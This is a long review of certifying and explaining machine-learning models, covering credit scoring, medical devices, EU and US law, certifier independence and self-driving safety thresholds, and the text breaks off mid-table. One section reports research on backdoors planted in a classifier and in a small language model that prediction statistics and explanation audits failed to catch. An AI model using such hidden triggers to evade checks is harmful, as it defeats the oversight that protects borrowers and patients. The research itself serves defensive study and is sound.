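In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use models simple enough to understand. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She says that an explanation of a black box "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would be the same as the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and nobody knows which cases those are.

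Her main example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. On data from one Florida county, a machine-learning program called CORELS produced a model of about the same accuracy with only three rules, each of which a defendant can check against his own record. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

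Rudin proposes a law banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A certifier could adopt the weaker rule without waiting for a law.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. The statement "with €1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" covers one decision, and it can be exactly true of a model that nobody understands. Rudin objects that such statements don't help people who need to combine the prediction with facts the model lacks, such as a judge who knows that a crime was unusually serious. This objection matters less to the borrower, who mainly wants to know what to correct or improve.

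She says that simple models are usually as accurate as complex ones on tables of meaningful quantities, which would include most credit records. For images, she says only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Interpretable models take more expertise to build, and companies earn less from a formula that anyone can copy.

Later work shows that interpretable models also have a problem when features are closely correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in this case, no ranking of the features' importance can be faithful to each model, stable when developers retrain the model, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. In the paper's example, a lender uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio. If it trains the same kind of model 20 times on the same data, changing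 only the random starting point, income may be the most important feature in half of the versions and the debt ratio in the other half. The researchers found such unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public data sets they examined.

Even a model simple enough for a borrower to read without help can give a reason that depends on chance. Lasso, a method that produces short linear formulas, can keep one of two correlated features and drop the other, and chance can determine which one it keeps.

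Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their attributions, reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. This gives a stable picture of the data. But the theorem concerns a feature's importance across all applicants, while the borrower wants to know why one model refused her. If 25 models are averaged, 24 of them had no part in that decision. If a different version of the model would have given a different reason, each explanation can still be faithful to its own version, and the fault lies in the arbitrary choice of version.

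### Certifying the explanation itself

A certifier can check explanations as well as predictions. For personal loans of up to €20,000, for example, the specification might require that correcting the stated reasons for a refusal reverses the decision in at least 95 of 100 cases. But researchers disagree about what makes an explanation faithful to the model.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three measures of faithfulness and proves that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, tests whether the stated reasons produce the decision without the rest of the input. Another, comprehensiveness, tests whether the decision changes when the stated reasons are removed.

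Suppose a model refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. The explanation "you missed a payment" passes the sufficiency test, because the missed payment alone would lead to refusal, but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the model would still refuse the applicant for the bankruptcy without it. The explanation is faithful if it is taken to mean that the missed payment was enough for refusal, but not if it is taken to mean that the refusal depended on the missed payment.

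Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing credit-denial notices. The method calculates Shapley values for groups of related features and reports the groups with the largest values. In one example, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule gives credit history and card use 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the card figure was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

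Reporting the largest single correction doesn't always work either. In the bankruptcy example, neither correction changes anything alone, so this method would give the applicant no reason.

The reasons given also depend on the choice of reference applicant. Nearly every applicant falls short on income when compared with somebody rich, but an applicant compared with somebody who barely qualified may fall short only on missed payments. The Wells Fargo researchers allow several references but illustrate their method with a favourable one, at the 75th percentile for each feature. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the approval limit, because the notice is supposed to show where the applicant fell short of qualifying.

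Grouping features can also hide the reason for a decision. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a high Shapley value for revolving credit does not show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. The difference matters because the applicant could pay off a balance, but only the card company can raise a limit.

### Two models that agree on every test case

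Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that a model's good predictions do not guarantee that its reasons are sound. Their "separation theorem" covers every measure that a certifier can calculate from the inputs, predictions and correct answers in the certification data, including accuracy, calibration and the coverage of conformal prediction.

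The proof constructs two models that differ only in how they use one input, which is zero throughout the certification data. Suppose a bank's form has a field v for a type of loan it doesn't yet offer, so v is zero for every current applicant. Model A calculates d − h, where d measures debts and h measures credit history, and refuses anyone with a result above zero. Model B calculates d − h + 8v and applies the same rule. An applicant with d = 1 and h = 3 gets −2 from both models, so both approve her. While v is zero, the models agree about every applicant, and any statistic based on their predictions is the same for both.

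Then the bank launches the new loan and v becomes 1. Model A still gives the applicant −2, but model B gives her +6 and refuses her. Shakhovska and colleagues tested a pair like this on synthetic data, also with a weight of 8. The two models made identical predictions during certification, but once the unused input became active, one was 82% accurate and the other 41%. The researchers also show that the result weakens gradually as the input departs from zero. If the input is nearly always close to zero, the certification statistics differ, but too little to be much help in telling the models apart.

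The proof is correct, but it only shows that such pairs exist. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that models in use typically contain such an input. They point to realistic cases with the same structure, such as a sensor that gives no signal in normal conditions, or a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a secret trigger.

The theorem also assumes that the certifier is limited to the data. Anyone who sets v to 1 and runs both models will see the difference without looking inside either. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that a certifier who can't inspect a model's internals can't rule out this kind of failure before the model goes into use. This is true under the theorem's restrictions, but they don't apply to a customer who can send the model any input. Such a customer would easily find a fault in one unused field,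 but a secret trigger phrase is much harder to find because there are too many phrases to try.

Verifying the models over a range of inputs would also reveal the difference. Suppose the certifier lets every input move by up to ε and asks how large ε can be before the applicant's approval turns into a refusal. In model A, the worst case raises d by ε and lowers h by ε, which adds 2ε to the result, so the decision is safe for any ε below 1. In model B, raising v as well adds another 8ε, so the decision is safe only for ε below 0.2. The two models therefore get different robustness certificates even though they agree on all the data.

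Shakhovska and colleagues nevertheless group certified robustness with the measures that cannot distinguish the models. This doesn't fit their own definition, because a robustness certificate depends on inputs near the data as well as on the data. Their grouping would be right if the certifier held v at zero because it was always zero in the data. The certificate should therefore cover changes in inputs that never vary in the data, or state that the model may not be used when those inputs vary.

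An ordinary explanation would not have helped the borrower here. When v is zero for her and for everyone in the reference group, SHAP gives v an attribution of zero in both models. The models differ in the weight on v, which an inspector can read from the formula. Shakhovska and colleagues use "explanation certification" to mean this kind of inspection, which has little to do with giving reasons to applicants.

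Their experiments show that inspection can fail too. They trained a simple classifier to predict which messages from Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine people would forward most, and planted a rare cue in some of the training messages. With the heaviest planting, the classifier classified messages as popular 88% of the time when the cue was added, up from 28%. Accuracy on validation data rose from 73% to 89%, so anyone watching only accuracy would have thought the model was improving. Their measure of how far the model's weights had shifted from a reference rose from 0.10 to 0.18, which was a warning sign, but their limit for withholding a certificate is 0.20, so the compromised model would still have passed.

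Researchers also planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attack worked 99% of the time once a fifth of the training texts in one class contained the phrase. The prediction statistics stayed almost the same, and an audit of the model's explanations also missed the trigger because none of the audited texts contained it.

Tests under more ordinary conditions give better evidence that predictions and explanations need separate checks. When Shakhovska and colleagues cut the training set from 4,000 messages to 300, the classifier's weights shifted well past the limit, to 0.33, while conformal coverage stayed at 91%, above the 90% target. A certificate for the predictions would have been valid, but the explanations would have depended heavily on which 300 messages were used for training.

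### Whether explanations help people catch errors

One argument for giving doctors or loan officers explanations is that a bad reason should alert them to a bad prediction. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

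Some clinicians instead saw predictions from a model with a deliberate bias, such as treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference could easily be due to chance. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, but this did not reliably make the clinicians wary of the predictions.

Rudin's criticism of heat maps suggests why. They show which parts of an image a model uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for labelling the same picture "Siberian husky" and "flute" look almost the same.

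In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) used explanations with more content. They asked 218 people to rate how suitable six job applicants were, based on their CVs and a score from an AI system. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected each score. When the score was too low, the chart was wrong in the same way. One chart showed that an applicant's final grade had strongly lowered the score, even though the CV listed above-average grades, so a careful reader could have caught the error.

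People noticed that something was wrong, as their ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not. The charts also made people feel they understood the system better, with an average rating of 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 without the charts.

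Hunsicker and colleagues expected the charts to make errors more noticeable but found no sign that they did. They discovered the harmful effect in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Only 40% of the participants had experience of selecting staff. Some earlier studies found that explanations help people detect errors, while others found that they make people rely on a system too much.

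Certifying that explanations are faithful would not solve this problem. The bar charts matched the scores they explained, yet they still led people to follow bad scores more closely. Explanations may be more useful to developers, who have time to investigate. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", printed on images from mobile machines. She thinks developers with an interpretable model, or even an explanation, could not have missed this.

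### Legal duties to give reasons

The refused borrower may have a legal right to an explanation whether or not explanations help people catch errors. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes two duties of lenders in the United States. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender to notify her if it refused her partly because of information in a credit report. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the lender to give her the specific reasons for the refusal or tell her how to get them.

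The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives a rejected applicant to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as Shanklin and colleagues report. The lender must include every principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose how to select the reasons. One method in the commentary compares the applicant with those who only just passed, and another compares the applicant with all applicants.

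These duties are still in force. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator responsible, stated in guidance that they apply equally to complex algorithms. It withdrew the guidance in 2025, and in April 2026 it removed Regulation B's test for practices with a discriminatory effect, but neither step changed the duty to give reasons.

Telling an applicant that the model is certified would not meet this duty. Regulation B explicitly rejects a similar answer, that she failed to reach a qualifying score, because it doesn't tell her what lowered the score. A certificate that the lender's method of selecting reasons is faithful would be more useful, because it could help the lender show that its notices are accurate. The lender would still have to send the notices.

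Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Rudin wrote in 2018, it was unclear whether that information had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice has since settled part of this question.

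In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A borrower can therefore demand an explanation from the agency that calculated her score.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data had been used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal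 a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

The court's suggestion resembles the method Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to change an input and run the model again. A list of SHAP values would be a weaker answer, since it may not even show whether a change would raise or lower the result.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses on the Act's list of high-risk systems, including credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when an employee makes the final decision based on the model's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't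 already provide the same right. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, so a patient generally could not use it to ask about a skin-lesion classifier.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted, the right to an explanation in Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the right is of little use without them.

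A certificate cannot fulfil any of these duties, because they require information about one person's case, and the certifier finished its work before that person applied. The closest exception would be a certified model as simple as the three rules from CORELS and published in full, but even then an applicant would work out the reasons from the rules, not the certificate.

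## What a certificate does for legal compliance

RBC Borealis also lists compliance with law and regulation among the benefits of certification. A company might want any of these from a certificate:

- Conformity to a standard means that the product or organisation meets the requirements of a technical document, such as ISO/IEC 42001.
- Compliance with a law means that it fulfils the legal duties that apply to it.
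- Permission to operate is a decision without which nobody may sell or use the product.
- Protection from liability means that people whom the product injures cannot win damages from its maker.

A company can meet a standard without complying with the law, comply with the law without being allowed to sell its product, and sell the product lawfully but still be liable for harm. Suppose a company develops a skin-lesion classifier and earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management system. It still breaks data-protection law if it trained the classifier on patient records it had no right to use. Even if it retrains the classifier lawfully and meets every other requirement, it can't sell the product in the EU until an outside assessor, called a notified body, issues a certificate. Once the classifier is on sale, a patient whose melanoma it misses may still win damages.

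Standards are usually voluntary, so a company can comply with the law without following any. *AI Certification* (2021) distinguishes voluntary certification to ethical principles from mandatory assessment against legal requirements. Voluntary schemes depend largely on customer demand.

Contracts can add further conditions, such as human review. In *Machine Learning in the Wild*, Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026) examined 173 open-source projects in fields such as healthcare, driving and finance. In 45 of the projects, a model made or directly informed decisions, and 36 of those had no built-in human check. They judged that 25 of the 45 potentially breached the terms of use of a model they relied on. The terms for OpenAI's GPT models, for example, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review.

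The EU AI Act classifies systems by use, so Arshid and colleagues go too far in treating all 45 projects as high-risk because of their field. A program that trades its owner's shares, for example, is not on the Act's high-risk list. But a company that builds a credit-scoring product on someone else's chatbot could satisfy the law and still lose access to the model. It may also struggle to document its product, because the Act does not oblige the chatbot's provider to hand over its technical documentation if the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

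### The EU AI Act's route to market

A company that sells credit-scoring software to banks would first classify the software under the EU's AI Act. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring, sorting CVs and marking exams as examples of listed uses. A listed system that performs only a narrow procedural task can be exempt, but not if it profiles people, as credit scoring does.

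The provider then has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, give users instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures and responsibilities for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

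The Act names the properties but sets no thresholds, such as a figure for "appropriate" accuracy. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI regulation and demonstrates it on automatic emergency braking. The procedure gives a clear pass or fail, but the paper leaves comparing the certified figure with an independently established regulatory threshold to future work.

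The next step is the conformity assessment, which the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out itself. The provider checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that it designed the system and monitors it as the documentation describes. Where the law requires a notified body, that body can also examine the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and inspect the trained model if nothing else can show whether the system complies.

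The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and, for most uses in Annex III, registers the system in an EU database. After that, the provider must collect data on how the system performs, report serious incidents, and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

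The CE mark on a credit-scoring product is only the company's own declaration, and no authority has to approve the product before a bank uses it.

### Credit scoring, medical devices and cars

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the route when it amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment affects the three kinds of product differently.

| | Credit scoring | Medical device | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
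| Reason it is high-risk | Use listed in Annex III | Needs a notified body under medical-device law | Needs approval under vehicle law |
| Assessment | By the provider | By a notified body, under medical-device law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Under vehicle law only |
| High-risk duties begin | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | When future vehicle rules include them |

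For credit scoring, the amendment mainly delayed the rules, which leaves the right to an explanation under Article 86 with little effect until December 2027. Credit-scoring systems do not need a notified body, because within Annex III only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need one. The amendment also helps banks check purchased models for bias. Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data for this in exceptional cases, and companies that use such systems now can too, under strict conditions. A bank might need this to test for discrimination by ethnic origin, which, unlike sex, data-protection law treats as sensitive.

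The amendment gave medical-device makers less than they had hoped for. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement*, reports that the Act's overlap with existing rules was a particular problem in their sector. The amendment moved machinery almost entirely out of the Act and into its own sector's law, but left medical devices in. Instead, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements can be limited because product law already gives equal protection. The notified body's assessment now also explicitly covers the maker's quality management system for AI.

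Most of the AI Act has never applied directly to cars, so a pedestrian detector needs no declaration under it, and the car's approval depends on vehicle law. The Act does require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under vehicle law, and the amendment brought the provisions on this into force on 27 July 2026. It also lets member states allow tests of AI systems in cars in real conditions.

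The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when the duties take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. A provider that launches a credit-scoring model in November 2027, before that date, can keep selling the same version without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigning the model, even if a redesign would improve it.

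### The missing standards

A provider may argue directly from the Act's general wording that its product complies. Most would rather follow a harmonised standard, a European technical standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

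Suppose a harmonised standard required the test data for a credit model to include at least 1,000 borrowers who had defaulted. A provider with 1,200 could cite the standard. Without the standard, the provider would have to persuade the authority that 1,200 was enough, and might learn only after launch that the authority disagreed.

For now, this presumption is mostly unavailable. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for the necessary standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

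The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. A provider that follows the standard gains a presumption that its procedures comply, but no presumption about its model's accuracy, data or robustness. The other standards were still under development in October. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption, because that standard is not harmonised under the Act.

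The gap also increases demand for notified bodies. A provider may assess its own biometric system without one only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute for those standards. Some product laws also let manufacturers forgo a notified body, but if the product contains high-risk AI, they can do so only if such standards or specifications cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

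Standards committees will also have to make some of the choices that the law leaves open. A committee that required a classifier to find 95 of 100 melanomas would be deciding that missing five was acceptable. Company experts do much of this work, and patients rarely take part. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

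### Certification catalogues in practice

Without finished standards, assessors can use certification catalogues, which are long lists of questions, criteria and measures. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried one from the German research organisation Fraunhofer on a small neural network that classifies emotions as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The artist Karen Palmer had used the network in *RIOT*, a film that changes with the viewer's facial expression.

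They assessed only its reliability and fairness, and it failed on both. They thought it worked well enough for its purpose and could be certified as reliable with better documentation and tests of robustness. Certifying it as fair would need much more work, because the developers had not defined which groups to compare or how to measure bias.

The choice of system made failure likely. Its developers had moved on to other projects, so they couldn't correct the faults. The installation's exact model was also not public, so the researchers had to assume it was the standard version.

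A more general weakness is that the catalogue's questions cover documentation and never address code directly. Autischer and colleagues see an advantage for companies with trade secrets, since documents alone might be enough for a certificate. But an assessor could also certify a model without running it. The catalogue was thorough but slow to use, with some nearly identical questions and little guidance on how to answer them.

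A catalogue from TÜV Austria is more technical, but the researchers could not use it because its publishers had not released it in full. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which describes the catalogue, limits the approach to supervised learning with low risk potential. That would exclude both the melanoma classifier and the credit model.

The Swiss scheme described by Denzel and colleagues requires tests. The researchers trained a skin-lesion classifier on 25,331 public images, then simulated camera noise and changes in lighting. Average accuracy was 72.6% with a small change in brightness and 67.5% with stronger noise and a larger brightness change combined. The second figure has a margin of error of ±35 percentage points, which puts its upper limit above 100%. The model's confidence scores also became less reliable, with the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy growing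 from 9 to 21 percentage points.

These results don't show whether the classifier should pass, because the example has no pass mark. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues explain that the applicant defines the performance measures and the expected performance, and must justify the choice of measures. This is reasonable for a scheme that must cover many products, but it means a certificate mainly shows that the company met its own target, unless the assessor is willing and able to reject a target that is too low.

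The later version of the scheme has 139 objectives, of which 62 concern human oversight, 36 reliability and only two safety. It has none for fairness yet, though Forster and colleagues plan to add some. They point out that no measure of fairness is universally accepted. They tested their methods on vehicle detection at construction sites as well as on skin lesions. The certification company CertX, which helped to develop the scheme, now bases its assessment services on it, according to ZHAW, the Zurich university that led the work.

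Fairness was the hardest property to assess in one case and was absent from the other. It matters most for uses such as credit scoring, where the Act leaves the assessment to the provider.

### Liability after certification

In the United States, premarket approval, the strictest form of medical device approval, protects manufacturers from many lawsuits. To get it from the FDA, a maker must provide reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter with this approval burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's blocked heart artery, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that federal law pre-empted, or overrode, the state-law claims that Riegel and his wife had brought over the catheter's design and labelling.

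Justice Scalia argued for the majority that a jury sees the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has helped, so it may demand a design that is worse overall. Justice Ginsburg dissented because she did not believe Congress had meant to take away injured patients' right to sue.

Patients can still sue a protected maker for breaking the FDA's own requirements, if state law allows it. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court let a woman sue over a failed pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared only as equivalent to an older product. Most medical devices that use AI reach the American market by such lighter routes, so their makers may sell them but lack the protection that Medtronic had in Riegel's case.

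The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not exempt certified products from liability. It explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A certificate may help the maker argue that the product was safe, but a court can still find it defective.

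Breaking safety rules affects a maker's liability more than following them does. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the maker has to prove otherwise. Makers can escape liability if the law required the feature that caused the harm. Some countries also keep an exemption for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

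The AI Act's delay weakens this for now. If a classifier misses a patient's melanoma in 2027, she cannot base the presumption on the Act's high-risk requirements, because they will not yet apply. She could still rely on a breach of medical-device law.

The directive will not help the refused borrower, because it covers death, injury, psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

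Pre-emption gives makers a reason to accept a strict review, but patients bear the harm from any fault the regulator misses. Pre-emption is therefore defensible only if the review is thorough and independent. If a self-assessed CE mark had the same effect, companies could give themselves immunity from lawsuits by certifying their own products.

### Who certifies the certifiers

National authorities designate notified bodies and check their competence and independence. But the maker usually chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so a strict body risks losing customers to a lenient one.

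The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland (one of several companies that use the TÜV name), approved PIP's quality system and design documents. The documents specified medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance, which gave staff time to hide the evidence. It never examined the business records or had the implants tested.

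French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP implants. In 2013, a court in Marseille sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it was not using the approved silicone. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the claimants in a French case.

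The assessment had covered PIP's documents and procedures, but the fraud was in the product. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device makers at least once every five years and to test samples. Assessors of AI systems could prevent a similar failure by using their power to examine the data, run tests and inspect the model.

PIP is a single case of deliberate fraud, and it does not show that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP was paying. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, gives better evidence about payment. Factories there usually chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central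 fund and rechecked some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the result does not show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone.

The EU has not adopted such a system for AI. The Act bars notified bodies from helping to design the systems they assess and from consultancy that would compromise their independence, but providers may still choose and pay them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) warns that industry can capture certifiers and recommends public-interest governance, independent oversight, disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, and regular checks on whether certifiers reach consistent results. An authority could check consistency by sending the same model to several certifiers.

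Qualified assessors are also scarce. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) discusses assurance cases, or safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developing or auditing one for AI takes expertise in both safety engineering and data science. The maker may want to hide part of the argument to protect trade secrets. Even with a well-defined procedure for assessing the case, it may be unclear when to accept it.

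The European Union postponed the high-risk duties, citing delays in setting up national systems for conformity assessment as well as the missing standards. Notified bodies for products such as medical devices can temporarily assess AI under their existing designation if authorities have already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin. Each designation will specify the kinds of AI that the body may assess, such as systems that process images or structured data, so bodies will need expertise in AI as well as in products such as implants.

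One advantage of a shortage of certifiers is that a certifier with a waiting list has less reason to fear losing a customer. But it also has less time for each product, and reading documents is quicker than testing models.

### Whether checkable claims can undermine accountability

Some researchers want developers to prove claims about their models without revealing the models. For example, a bank could use cryptography to prove that its secret credit model reached a certain score on a test. An outsider could check the proof without seeing the model or trusting the bank.

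Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that such methods can make accountability worse. Researchers have to make simplifying assumptions to turn a complicated question of governance into a computation. Paris, Moon and Guo find systematic fallacies in these assumptions, and believe dishonest companies could exploit these fallacies to gain undeserved trust.

Suppose a bank proves that its model is equally accurate for men and women in a test set of 10,000 applicants. The proof is valid, but the bank chose the applicants and left out part-time workers, for whom the model is much less accurate. A regulator might accept the proof instead of asking for the lending records.

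Supporters of these methods can reply that a human assessor may also check the wrong claim, and that a proof at least prevents the developer from lying about the result. Cryptography can also confirm that the model in use is the one the assessor examined. A similar check could have exposed PIP, whose implants differed from the design TÜV Rheinland had approved.

Paris and colleagues accept verification but want rigorous processes that combine technical and non-technical checks. A proof could confirm that the bank is using the approved model, and an assessor could examine whether the test included the right applicants. The danger is that a regulator with too few assessors will accept the proof and skip the assessor's check.

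## Self-driving cars and the meaning of "safe enough"

Before anyone can certify a self-driving car as safe enough, somebody has to choose a threshold. Four are in common use:

- **Average driver:** The car does no more harm per mile than human drivers do today, including drunk, tired and distracted ones.
- **Careful and competent driver:** The car is at least as safe as a person who drives well. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses this standard.
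- **Set factor:** The car does, say, half as much harm as the average driver, or 10% less, as in RAND's scenarios for early introduction.
- **No unreasonable risk:** The car creates no risk that society would find unacceptable in the circumstances. Safety standards for car electronics have long used this wording.

Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people over a certain distance, four of them cyclists. Over the same distance, a fleet of automated cars would kill 50 people, eight of them cyclists. The fleet would halve total deaths but double cyclist deaths.

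The fleet easily passes the average-driver test. It also passes a test that requires it to be twice as safe, but not one that requires it to be three times as safe. Neither test accounts for who dies. If a regulator applied the threshold to cyclists separately, the fleet would fail. But applying a strict rule to every group can also give a bad result. If the fleet killed only ten people, five of them cyclists, the regulator would have to reject it because of one extra cyclist death, even though it would save 90 lives.

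Under the careful-driver standard, whether the cars are safe enough depends on why the cyclists die. If the cars turn across cyclists whom an attentive driver would have seen, they drive worse than a careful person in that situation, however many drunk-driving deaths they prevent elsewhere. The British Act's phrase "level of safety" could mean safety overall or safety in each situation. The Act also requires ministers to aim for better road safety in Great Britain as a whole. In 2025, the government said it would fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

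The unreasonable-risk threshold deals most directly with the cyclists. Few people would call it reasonable to leave the fault in place if engineers know about it and could fix it in a month. If nobody knows how to fix it, some would accept it for the sake of the 50 lives saved, but Koopman, who gives the example of the school crossing, would not. This threshold's weakness is that it contains no number, so two competent assessors can disagree about the same car.

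### How many miles a threshold takes

Suppose a car has a chance r of causing a death on each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without causing a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. For n miles without a death to give 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, this chance must be at most 5%. That requires rn to be at least about 3, so the car must drive at least about 3/r miles without causing a death.

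Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this in 2016 to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer is 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12 and a half years. Stricter thresholds take longer:

| Threshold | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
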